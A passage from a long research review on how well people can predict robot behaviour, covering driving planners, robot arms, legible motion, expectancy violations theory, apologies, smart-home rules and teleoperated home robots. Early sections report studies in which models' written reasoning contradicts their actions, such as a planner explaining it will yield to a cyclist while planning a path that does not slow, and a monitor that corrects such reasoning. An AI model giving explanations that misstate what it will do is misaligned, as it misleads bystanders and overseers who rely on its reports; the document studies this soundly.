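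The planners did far worse with rare hazards. The researchers used an image generator to add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The planner trained for consistency produced both a fitting reason and a matching path in five of them (7.6%). Alpamayo 1.5, a newer version of the open-source model, did so in 4.6%. In a scene with a cyclist in the road, its written explanation was that it would yield, but its planned path steered without slowing down. Another planner, trained only for accurate paths, gave the need to slow down as its reason but produced a path that sped up. A pedestrian who trusted a display reading "yielding" would have been in danger. However, the paths were planned for altered images, and no car drove them.

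Even if a model's stated reasoning always matched its path, that would not prove that the reasoning produced the path. As Foutter and colleagues concede, a model could generate the path first and then a justification to match. Bystanders could accept that, provided that the two also matched in unusual situations.

### Grippers that ignore the written intention

Robot arms can also succeed at a task while their written reasoning is wrong about what they are doing. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short text before every ten steps of movement. They ran it on 1,509 simulated household tasks. For each text that stated an intention to grasp or release something, they measured whether the gripper's fingers moved more than 2 millimeters in the stated direction during the next ten steps.

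The gripper's fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and didn't move detectably in the other 76.1%. Some cases without movement may be harmless, because a robot can reasonably say it will pick up an object while still approaching it. The opposite movements are harder to excuse. When the robot's text described a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened, so a person waiting to take a cup from the robot would have done better to ignore the text.

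Correcting the robot's stated reasoning barely improved its performance. Karnik and colleagues built a monitor that detects reasoning likely to be wrong and steers the model toward better wording. With the monitor, the robot's statements about whether it was holding something went from 69.3% to 90.2% accurate, but it still completed about 78% of its tasks. In a separate test on 100 tasks, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish in its place and 91% with no reasoning. These differences were not statistically significant.

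The same monitor worked much better on Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the model approached a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with correct reasoning, the planned path slowed toward a stop. Across the 300 hardest of 888 simulated drives, steering the reasoning cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. The written reasoning evidently affected the driving, even though Foutter and colleagues found the same model failing to brake for a cyclist.

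Results can differ even for a single model. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA a corrupted instruction in tasks where only language determined the goal, and restoring the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. The reasoning may therefore help the model choose an object but have little effect on when the gripper opens or closes. A bystander with a hand near the gripper needs to know that timing, so a deployer would have to test whether the reasoning affects it before putting the text on a display.

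### When a new instruction doesn't change the reach

A guest in a kitchen might expect a robot to do what its owner has just asked. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how far the instruction determines what a robot does. They ran two learned policies on real robots, in six scenes with six objects each. Within each scene, they changed only the instruction, naming a different object that was visible and within reach.

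After the request changed to a new object, π0.5 still went for the original object, which it associated with that scene, in 80.8% of trials and for the new one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. Both policies usually picked up the wrong object without difficulty, so an ordinary success rate would have hidden the problem.

A simple classifier could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly from the policies' internal activity, so the policies had encoded the new word. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence changed their performance more in some tasks than in others. In simulated tasks where the scene suggested what to pick up, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. In tasks where only the instruction revealed the goal, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

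Jiang and colleagues examined the policies' internal workings for an explanation. By one measure, the instruction accounted for about a tenth of the influence on π0.5's movements in the real scenes, far less than the other inputs. Training on robot tasks had also reorganized π0.5's internal representations around the scene more than around the requested object. The researchers don't claim that either finding proves the cause.

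Bystanders may then need to know the robot's habits to predict what it will do. A resident who has watched it fetch tomato sauce from the same counter every evening might correctly expect it to do so again, even when somebody asks for barbecue sauce. A guest who hears the request but has never seen the robot work would wrongly expect the barbecue sauce.

### Training a policy to move legibly

Supporters of learned policies can reply that a robot doesn't need words if its movement shows where it is going. Engineers can train for that directly, and two recent methods do so with diffusion models, which start with a random path and remove the randomness in steps until a plausible movement remains. The model learns what is plausible from demonstrations, so engineers can influence the style of movement by choosing the demonstrations.

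In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) first trained an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 simulated demonstrations per task, ranging from nearly straight paths to strongly curved ones. They then froze it and added two small networks that adjust its output, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, a geometric test draws an ellipse around the space between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, observers might confuse the two, so the robot uses the legible style. Otherwise it uses the efficient one.

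In one task, a small wheeled robot drove to one of two goals in a simulated room. The researchers gave each trip two scores, one for how far the robot stayed from the wrong goal, with more weight on the start of the trip, and one for how short its path was. They scaled both scores so that the training demonstrations ranged from 0 to 1. The comparison included an earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, which always pulls the path away from the wrong goal.

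| Policy | Ambiguous goals: separation | Ambiguous goals: efficiency | Clear goals: separation | Clear goals: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.06 | −0.07 |
| Style-conditioned policy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The style-conditioned policy made a moderate detour when the goals were easy to confuse and drove almost straight when they weren't. Legibility Diffuser separated the goals more clearly but took very long paths even when the goals were hard to confuse. The style-conditioned policy is also unlikely to exaggerate more than its demonstrations did. This limit could be an advantage, because people in Dragan and Srinivasa's tests began to doubt where a dot was going when its arc became too large.

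The researchers also ran the policy on a real arm reaching for one of two blocks. The policy took an average of five seconds to compute a movement, and a pedestrian would walk several meters in that time.

The Legibility Modulator, from *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, adds a dial. To label its training paths, it assigns each position a value that depends on how clearly that position points to the true goal:

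value = −log P(true goal | position)

The probability comes from a bell curve centered on each goal, so nearer goals are more likely. Suppose each curve has a standard deviation of 1 meter. If the robot in the lobby is equally far from both doors, the left door has a probability of 0.5 and the value is 0.69. If the robot is 2 meters from the left door and 2.5 meters from the right, the probability rises to about 0.75 and the value falls to 0.28. The sum of the values along a path, with more weight on the early ones, is low for a legible path.

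The researchers ranked their simulated paths by this total and rescaled the ranks to run from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). They describe 0 as the most predictable setting, but in the formula it is only the middle of the ranking. One diffusion model then learned to draw a rough path for any value on this scale, and another learned to turn that path into robot actions.

At its most legible setting, the method did about as well as Legibility Diffuser. In a simulated arm task, its separation score for one target was 3.88, compared with 3.05 for an ordinary policy and 3.94 for the most legible demonstration. The arm always reached its target, and adjusting the legibility setting changed the motion smoothly. The researchers suggest that deliberate ambiguity may be useful against an adversary. On a sidewalk, the legibility setting would be another thing known to the deployer but not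 to bystanders.

Neither project had people judge the robot's motion, and both research groups leave such tests to future work. The scores measure the geometry of the paths, which may not match how people interpret them. Both methods also show only the robot's destination, which did not help people passing the robot in the Michigan corridor. The Modulator's score leaves out speed, so slowing down does not change it.

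These methods show that a learned policy's movements need not be opaque. An engineer can choose a style of motion and measure whether the robot adopts it. Most of the written plans do not currently offer both.

### Rules given to a learned model in words

The model receives a robot constitution as text, just as it receives instructions. Suppose a deployer adds the rule "Reach with the arm farther from any person." The model might write a plan that follows the rule and then reach with the arm its training associates with the scene, even if that arm is closer to the person. An engineer who checked only the plans, and not the movements, would report full compliance.

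Counting correct movements doesn't show whether a robot is following a rule. If the rule is to use the arm farther from the visitor, a robot that usually works with its left arm will appear to follow it when visitors usually stand on its right, even if the rule has no effect. The engineer has to keep the scene the same, reverse the rule and see whether the robot switches arms. Jiang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with objects. If the robot doesn't switch, it will break the original rule when a visitor stands on its left.

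Rules in words are probably more dependable when they decide whether the robot acts than when they govern how it moves. In a system where one model reasons and another moves the robot, a task that the first refuses never reaches the second. A rule about how to move, such as keeping a certain speed or distance, has to be translated from words into motion and may be lost in the process. A deployer can put a separate program between the model and the motors to enforce such a limit whatever the model has written, and people nearby could then rely on the limit.

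## What happens when a robot breaks an expectation

A robot that always keeps to an enforced limit will still sometimes surprise people nearby, because they have expectations that no limit covers. Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher, began developing expectancy violations theory in the late 1970s to explain how people react when others stand closer or farther away than expected. Researchers now also use the theory to study reactions to machines.

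### From expectation to judgment

In the theory, people start an encounter with expectations that depend on who the other party is, how the two are related and where they are. These expectations can be predictions about what usually happens or norms about what ought to happen, and the two can differ. Cheon and Shin use the term "robot privilege" for the unspoken expectation in Seoul that people will yield to robots and not the reverse. A pedestrian there may correctly predict that a robot won't move over for her and still think it should.

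People overlook small departures from what they expect. A departure counts as a violation once it falls outside the range they would accept as normal. It then distracts them from what they were doing and draws their attention to whoever caused it. In one experiment from *Nonverbal expectancy violations and conversational involvement*, 51 pairs of people talked for ten minutes, and then one member of each pair became much more or much less involved in the conversation. The change was unexpected and distracting enough to count as a violation.

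Next, people judge whether the unexpected act was good or bad. If the act is ambiguous, they rely on their opinion of the other party (its "reward valence"), which includes what they stand to gain from it. When a delivery robot stops abruptly on a sidewalk, a customer waiting for lunch may therefore interpret the stop more charitably than a pedestrian behind the robot, who gains nothing from the delivery.

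*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the four cases that result. The sidewalk examples here are invented:

| | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | Positive violation: the robot backs up to let a stroller through | Negative violation: it stops dead in front of the stroller |
| Expected | Positive confirmation: it waits at a red light | Negative confirmation: it honks at a person in its way, as it did yesterday |

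Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016), in *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory*, tested the theory with "embodied agents", machine partners that helped people make a decision. Agents that surprised people favorably were more attractive to work with than any other partner, including humans. But agents that surprised people unfavorably did no worse than agents that were bad in the expected way. This second finding complicates the case for rules about robot behavior, because a rule can make unpleasant behavior predictable, but people may not like the robot any better for it. They can at least plan around predictable behavior, a benefit that ratings of a partner don't measure.

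### What people expect before the robot moves

Most people have encountered few robots, so they base their expectations on other things. *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of students who lived with a robot kitten, traces the students' expectations to the media, robots they already knew and the kitten's resemblance to an animal. Some expected too much and were disappointed, while others expected something familiar and were pleasantly surprised.

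A robot's appearance also affects why people think it acts as it does. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025), 180 people in the United Kingdom each saw a picture of one of three household robots. On a 100-point scale of human likeness, Toyota's Human Support Robot scores about 10, the small humanoid Nao 46, and the very lifelike Nadine 97. Participants read descriptions of ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each.

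Most of the 1,800 explanations mentioned a mental capacity such as knowing, wanting or seeing. The share was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with appearance was significant but weak (0.18), and people mentioned programming about equally often for all three. People thus look for something a robot saw or wanted even when it looks like a machine. The visitors did the same when they thought the robot R5 had plans for the bucket in its pen. Some of Kopecka and Such's participants mentioned routines, such as a regular mealtime, but a passerby would have to know the routine to think of it. The researchers suggest that describing the robots as autonomous may have encouraged people to credit them with minds.

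A humanlike body also raises expectations about movement. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes the view that people expect a humanlike robot to behave like a person and find it eerie when it moves mechanically. The eyes that some companies put on delivery robots might similarly lead pedestrians to assume the robot has seen them.

A robot's behavior can soon outweigh what people had heard about it. In *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, Horstmann and Krämer (2020) told 162 people, nearly all students, that the robot Nao had sophisticated conversational skills. Half also read that it would become a helpful assistant, and half that it would compete with humans for tasks. Participants then played a guessing game and exchanged personal details with Nao, which a hidden experimenter controlled. For some of them, Nao made grammatical mistakes, understood little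 beyond "yes" and "no", and misunderstood several answers. These failures lowered people's opinion of the robot more than the competitor story did. A pedestrian has much less time to revise a first impression than these participants had.

### Leniency toward robots, and its limits

People judge a robot partly by the norms they apply to each other, though perhaps less strictly. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, asked 85 people to find figures on a "Where's Waldo" poster. After a minute, a robot or a person came closer to them than strangers normally stand. The experimenter had told participants to ignore the robot or person, so their situation was more like a bystander's than in most laboratory studies.

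Two coders watched video of the participants and gave their reactions three scores, each from 1 to 5. The total averaged 11.26 when a person came too close and 9.71 when the robot did. Participants reacted more strongly to the person in both unfriendly ways, such as looking anxious, and friendly ways, such as smiling. They moved away from the person and the robot to a similar extent.

Joosse and colleagues suggest that people excused the robot as they might a small child, because they didn't expect it to know the convention. But the robot's motor noise could also have warned people that it was coming, whereas the humans wore soft shoes. The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers calculate that they needed 136 participants, and their earlier analysis of the same experiment led to the opposite conclusion.

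People may be less lenient toward robots that look capable. In an experiment by Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, 56 people escaped from a virtual hotel during a fire alarm. Their route led through a corridor 2.2 meters wide with four robots in it. For half the participants, the corridor had niches just big enough for a robot. Each participant made the escape four times, and the robots behaved differently each time:

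| Behavior | What the robots did | Average rank (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Pulled over to the side, into niches if there were any | 1.29 |
| Line escape | Kept moving along the walls | 2.25 |
| Freeze | Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Shortest path | Drove down the middle toward the exit | 3.55 |

People who met a robot that kept moving along the wall felt it delayed them more if their corridor had niches (p = 0.038), although measurements of how people walked showed no significant difference between the groups with and without niches. The robots that froze or took the shortest path ignored the niches too, but people did not judge them more harshly for it. Zhou and colleagues propose that purposeful movement along the wall made the robots seem aware of the space, so people expected more of them than of a robot that simply stopped.

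If this is right, engineers who make a robot more considerate will also make its lapses more noticeable. But the effect was small (r = 0.15), and the researchers did not measure participants' expectations. Whether people had noticed the niches made no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to unconscious perception. However, everyone in the corridor with niches also had a trial in which the robots hid in them, so some participants already knew that the robots could do this. A simpler explanation is that these participants may have compared the robots' behavior with what they had seen in that earlier trial, rather than with what they inferred from the robots' apparent skill.

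### Making the same mistake three times

The theory suggests that people should mind a familiar failure less than a new one. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested this with 54 people who each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot failed on purpose in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding something. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once.

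The first failure lowered average trust from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale. After the second, trust rose slightly among people who had seen the same failure again and fell slightly among those who had seen a new one. The theory predicts this pattern, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). People who saw varied failures did rate the robot as significantly less intelligent after the second failure, but not after the third. The researchers concluded that repeating the same failure reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than varied failures did, but their data do not establish this for trust.

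Stronger support for consistency comes from people who had time to learn. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Benford and colleagues of professional dancers, who gradually came to trust an unpredictable robot as they got better at anticipating its particular patterns. A visitor who sees a robot pause once can't tell whether this is a habit or a fault. (As Dragan's training studies showed, even people who watch a robot repeatedly may learn little about an unnatural way of moving.)

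A first-time visitor is likely to interpret a robot's behavior as she would a person's. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) describes a girl who offered her trash to a moving trash barrel. Technical problems made it slow to respond, and she took the delay as a refusal. If a person had hesitated like that, she would probably have been right. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024) points out that people rarely state such expectations to each other, so engineers have to make them explicit for robots, since even a consistent rule can leave them out.

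### Broken rules and unknown rules

Bystanders' surprise doesn't reliably show whether a robot has broken its own rules. The robot that slowed down beside the window cleaner may have surprised people while following its rules exactly. If it had broken them by hurrying through the gap, it would have seemed fine.

People notice when a robot breaks a rule they know. In public comments collected for *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), people complained of self-driving cars that ran red lights and stop signs or parked in a bus stop. One commenter had seen cars "signal one direction then proceed in another", which broke an expectation set by the cars' own signals rather than by law. These commenters could say exactly what the cars had done wrong, but the girl with the trash could not have, because she didn't know how the barrel was supposed to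 work.

A robot that follows a rule bystanders don't know can look rude or broken. In a conversation transcribed in *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), a man asks a robot to stop dancing, and it continues. It then tells him that he only has to say "stop dancing". When he does, it replies that it can't stop because it isn't dancing. The reply would make sense if the command worked only during a dance, but the people watching laugh and say the robot is "trolling" him.

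Exceptions to known rules cause similar trouble. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which a car may cross a solid line only to get carefully around a stalled vehicle. The system can determine that the exception justified crossing the line, but a pedestrian who knows only the rule will think the car broke the law. One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted automated vehicles to drive in ways that other people interpret as law-abiding. To achieve that, engineers would have to consider which exceptions the public knows, as well as what the law allows.

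Experiments that compare reactions to a broken rule and an unknown one are hard to find. Burgoon's theory gives no reason to expect a difference if both are equally surprising and unwelcome, since a bystander judges the robot by her expectations, not by its rules. But research on promises suggests there may be a difference. Nesset and colleagues, cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues, found that trust fell further when a robot promised to do better and failed again than when it had not responded to its failure. A published rule is a kind of promise, so a deployer that breaks one may lose more trust than a deployer that never published any, though only among people who had read the rule.

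*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports experiments in which participants judged the same act by a person, a company or a robot. They considered the act about equally wrong whoever did it. They blamed the company about as much as the person, but in most conditions they blamed the robot somewhat less. A bystander may therefore excuse a robot but still blame its deployer, although the experiments did not test a deployer's responsibility for its robot.

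### When people want an explanation, and which kind

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot. Participants read several of six short scenarios in which the robot did something odd. In one, somebody asks it to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups behind. After each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

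Across the 120 responses, the odds of wanting an explanation were 3.30 times as high for each additional point of surprise (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). For a person with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation, one more point of surprise corresponds to a chance of about 77%, with an interval from about 66% to 85%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis seems to treat the responses as independent although each person gave several.

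Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that led to the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only its overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

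When the robot did something unexpected, people wanted to know why, for example that it couldn't open the dishwasher with its hands full. Telling them that it was opening the dishwasher was nearly useless because they already knew that. A sign like "TURNING LEFT" can prevent surprise, but it does little to explain unexpected behavior because it states only the action and not the reason.

These results favor rule-based control in one respect. Wang and colleagues work with robots whose programs attach a condition to each plan, so the robot can report the condition that led to its action, which is the kind of explanation people found most useful. A learned policy might produce an equally helpful explanation, but an engineer would have to check that it matched what the robot did.

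The researchers also wrote a program that determines when the robot should explain its actions. For each action, it stores a list of actions a user would expect next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it beforehand, and the program adds the action to the list so that the user hears the explanation only once. The program can keep a separate list for each person, because someone who didn't give the robot its order may not know why it is heading for the kitchen.

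Keeping a list of the explanations each person has heard could work in a home with four residents. On a sidewalk, the robot would meet a new person every few seconds and have no list for any of them. If it used one list for everybody, it would give the explanation to the first pedestrian but not the second. Treating everybody as new would make it talk almost constantly.

### Apologies, and people who have walked on

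Nearly all the evidence on repairing trust comes from people who were working with a robot. In the puzzle experiment, the robot sometimes ignored its failures. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologized and asked the participant to fix any problem. And sometimes it named the failure, apologized and made any repair that was needed.

When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grip it, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the mistake, whether vaguely or more fully, than if it stayed silent. The fuller acknowledgement was not significantly better than the vague one. Both included an apology, so it's unclear from the experiment how much the apology contributed. Participants also knew beforehand that the robot could detect some of its mistakes, so its silence may have disappointed them further.

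Acknowledging the failure made no significant difference after the robot froze, which is the failure most like a delivery robot's unexplained stop. Some participants had taken the pause for ordinary "processing time". Tabatabaei and colleagues suspect that calling the pause a failure may even lower trust, because it draws attention to something people would otherwise have tolerated. A robot that apologized for every hesitation on a busy street could lower trust in the same way.

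An apology can also improve people's feelings about a robot more than their confidence in it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes construction-style tasks where a robot responded to its errors with facial expressions and sounds. People felt better about the interaction afterward, but their belief that the robot was reliable only partly recovered. Older workers responded better to explanations and evidence of actual work.

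The closest evidence about bystanders comes from a white, box-shaped robot in Sydney that asked passers-by for help through its peephole. The message came while the robot was still stuck, so people could help. In interviews with Yu and colleagues, nine people said they had enjoyed being needed, and five said they felt closer to the robot. Some passers-by came over only after they saw others looking inside, so an explanation can attract more people than the robot reaches by itself. However, this evidence comes only from people who had chosen to stop.

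A bystander who has already walked on is unlikely to hear a robot's apology or explanation, and neither can help her predict the robot's behavior if she never meets it again. Tests of apologies or explanations in this situation are hard to find. A deployer can publish an explanation later, as Starship did after the collision in Tallinn. Such an explanation would be most useful to people who pass the robots every day if it named a condition they could recognize next time.

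A robot's actions may help more than its words when a person is about to leave. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. A robot blocking a sidewalk can similarly move out of the way, which helps a pedestrian even if she never learns why it was there.

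## Whether the findings carry over to shared homes

Most of the evidence on whether people can foresee a robot's behavior comes from laboratories, streets and public buildings, and much of it concerns first encounters. A pedestrian may meet a delivery robot only once, but people who live with a robot can watch it do the same chores in the same rooms for months, and they can usually ask the person who set it up.

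However, a household's rules are private and sometimes unwritten. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026), a report on home robots at a Chinese technology fair, describes a China Mobile robot dog that can operate household appliances. When its owner tells it to follow her usual habits, a large AI model works out what to do with the rice cooker. A guest who overhears the command doesn't know what those habits are.

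### Foreseeing what household rules will do

Many smart homes run on rules that residents write, such as "If it starts raining, then close all the windows." Researchers call this trigger-action programming, and people can program robots the same way. With PRogramAR, a system that simulates the robot's intended behavior in augmented reality, 17 people aged 18 to 83 programmed a robot to help them with three tasks. Studies of smart-home rules are therefore a reasonable guide to how well people could understand a robot's household rules if they saw them.

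Most of the smart-home rules people want are short. *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which more than 300 people wrote 1,590 programs. One trigger and one action were enough for 77.9% of the behaviors they wanted.

People can misunderstand even a short rule, because "if" can introduce either an event, which happens at one moment, or a state, which lasts. Huang and Cakmak drew this distinction in 2015 and, according to Zancanaro and colleagues, thought users might struggle with it. Suppose a resident gives a robot the rule "If there is a guest in the living room, offer her a drink." The software checks its rules repeatedly, so the robot keeps offering her drinks for as long as she is there. With "When a guest comes in", it would offer one each time she entered, including when she came back from the bathroom.

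Zancanaro and colleagues tested how well 30 psychology students could predict such results. The students were mostly women of about 20, and none had programming experience. Each read six scenarios that gave a desired outcome and one or two rules meant to achieve it, then chose among four descriptions of what would happen. Half the scenarios used "if" throughout, and the other half used "when" for events and "while" for states. Students got 64% right with "if" and 79% with "when" and "while", compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

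Two of the six scenarios contained faulty rules. In one, a rule triggered repeatedly, like the offer of drinks, and in the other, two rules kept setting each other off. Half the participants had read beforehand that the system checks its rules in a repeating cycle. These are the numbers who answered the faulty scenarios correctly:

| | "If" rules | "When" and "while" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Had read about the cycle | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
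| Had not read about it | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Reading about the cycle made a significant difference only with the "if" rules. Across all six scenarios, average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.1 on a five-point scale. It did not differ significantly with the wording, so people were about as confident with the wording that produced more mistakes.

Participants could consult the rules and a tutorial throughout the experiment, which visitors to a home can't expect to do. Better wording may also help less than this experiment suggests. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) tested 85 non-programmers and found that "when" may be no better than "if" at helping people tell events from states. The benefit in the earlier experiment may have come mostly from "while".

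In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) identified ten kinds of fault and, in a larger experiment, showed 153 people a series of rules, half of them faulty. For most kinds of fault, people again found it harder to predict what a faulty rule would do. Fixing faulty rules also takes time. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, 30 people spent a total of 84 hours repairing rules in a simulated smart home.

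Faults often come from combining rules that make sense separately. If two rules have the same trigger and one locks a door while the other unlocks it, a resident may believe the door is locked when it isn't. Such faults are more likely in a home where several people write rules. Suppose one resident tells a robot to keep the living-room door closed while the heating is on, and another tells it to open the door while the cat is waiting there. If the cat waits while the heating is on, the robot might repeatedly open and close the door. Knowing only their own rule, neither resident could have foreseen this, and a guest would probably think the robot was broken.

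People also do not always agree on what counts as a fault. In an exploratory survey of 447 people about tools for checking smart-home rules, participants did not necessarily object to the patterns that the tools flagged as undesirable. The share of participants who successfully wrote a policy for their devices ranged from over 90% in some scenarios to none in others.

### Living with another person's settings

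Most people in a shared home did not write the rules its devices follow. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who configure a smart home "pilot users" and the others "passenger users". Passengers have less control over the devices and find it harder to fit them into their daily lives. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of how families use energy, adds that passengers know less about the settings. It also criticizes many smart-home systems for building in a fixed idea of efficiency and giving household members little help in disagreeing about it.

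Robots could make such disagreements more visible. If one resident has scheduled a robot to clear the dining table at nine every evening, it may take apart a jigsaw puzzle that another resident has been working on all week. The resident who set the schedule could have predicted what the robot would do, but the other resident could have done so only if someone had told them about the schedule.

Residents do have someone to ask. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) summarizes research by Geeng and Roesner on the "smart home driver", the person who manages the devices, usually a man. Others in the home rely on him to deal with changes and problems. This gives residents an advantage over pedestrians, who can't ask a delivery company why its robot has stopped, but only while the driver is available and willing to explain. It also leaves everyone else dependent on him. *Understanding and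 Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, a study by Zeng and Roesner, points out that the technology in homes with several users sometimes lacks a way to make its behavior clear to all of them.

Guests depend on their hosts in the same way. Google explains in its privacy advice for owners of Nest devices that a thermostat can detect whether anyone is home and that a smoke detector can detect someone passing underneath. If owners aren't sure whether a roommate, guest or tenant would care, Google suggests that they "just ask". A guest therefore finds out about the sensors only if the host thinks to mention them.

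Cleaners, nannies and carers return to a home every week or every day, so they have time to learn how a robot usually behaves, but somebody else decides what it does. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the United Kingdom, cites earlier findings that the person who installs a device generally sets the terms of its use. A worker may also hesitate to ask her employer about behavior she doesn't understand, such as why the robot keeps following her into the bedroom.

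Sometimes the person who controls a home's devices doesn't want the others who live there to understand what the devices are doing. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) describes work by McKay and Miller on abusers who use smart devices to control a partner's heating, hot water and lighting. An abuser could use a robot in the same way, and the victim might be unable to tell whether it was malfunctioning or following the abuser's command. Rules would not help the victim, because the abuser would write them.

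These studies of privacy, control and everyday experience provide good evidence that people in the same home know very different amounts about the same device. Those who know less probably predict its behavior less accurately, but this is an inference, because the studies don't measure how often passengers or cleaners mispredict a device.

### What home robots tell the people near them

1X sells the humanoid robot NEO for about $20,000. It is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms). The lighted rings on its head, called "Emotive Ear Rings", show its "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)", according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. A guest who knew what the lights meant might learn that NEO was low on power or had noticed her, but not that it was going to the bathroom to get the laundry.

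NEO's owners give the robot a list of chores, schedule when it should do them, and can monitor it from a phone app. Other people in the home could also foresee much of what the robot will do if the owner put a copy of the list on the refrigerator.

People can also talk to NEO, so a guest could ask it what it is doing, which bystanders can't usually do with a delivery robot. But the answer would help only if it matched the robot's next movement, and tests of other learned policies give reason to doubt that it would. 1X advertises a noise level of 22 decibels for NEO, lower than that of a modern refrigerator. Residents will probably welcome the quiet, but the blind and low-vision people whom Bhat and Zhao interviewed wanted robots to make a distinctive sound.

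Walls also make a home robot harder to understand, because it often works out of sight and then comes through a doorway. *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (2026) describes a system that keeps people informed about a robot working in another area. In the study, 30 adults each asked for something such as water or fruit, and a robot went to a separate area, searched for it, tried to grasp it and brought it back. Because they had made the requests, they already knew why the robot had left and what it would be carrying. A guest who had not heard the request would need to be told this as well as the robot's progress.

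People who know which chore a robot is doing can predict what it will attempt, but not reliably whether it will succeed. In September 2026, Figure AI had its robot try to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes not used in its training. 龚 reports that it completed about 56% of the tasks. People who know only the chore also can't predict what the robot will do when a task goes wrong, and a child or pet may be standing next to it when that happens.

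### When a person takes over

Home robots often have a human operator whom nobody in the home can see. Fortune (2025) noted that when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried 1X's robot NEO in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously. For complicated chores, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled its body and saw through its cameras. A year later, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as working under an operator's control. 1X says the robot is autonomous by default and that owners can schedule an "Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know. Owners can also steer it from anywhere, so at any moment its software, a company employee or its owner may be controlling NEO.

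The robot's body looks the same in all three cases. The ear rings are the main clue, since 1X says they light up while remote control is active, according to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*. But the rings also show battery level and attention, and a first-time visitor has no reason to connect a glowing ring with a remote operator. The owner has to agree to a session by a company operator (TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 2025) and so knows about it in advance, but nobody has to ask the guest. A very observant pedestrian on the streets of Seoul might spot the person with the controller, but NEO's operator may be in another city.

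A change of controller matters for prediction because people learn a robot's habits by watching it, and the habits belong to whoever or whatever is in control. Suppose a robot's software waits for people at doorways 90% of the time, while its operators, who are in a hurry to finish, wait only 30% of the time. Each controls the robot for half the day. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a visible indicator could be worth:

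| | Correct when software is in control | Correct when an operator is in control | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects the robot to wait | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Can tell who is in control | 90% | 70% | 80% |

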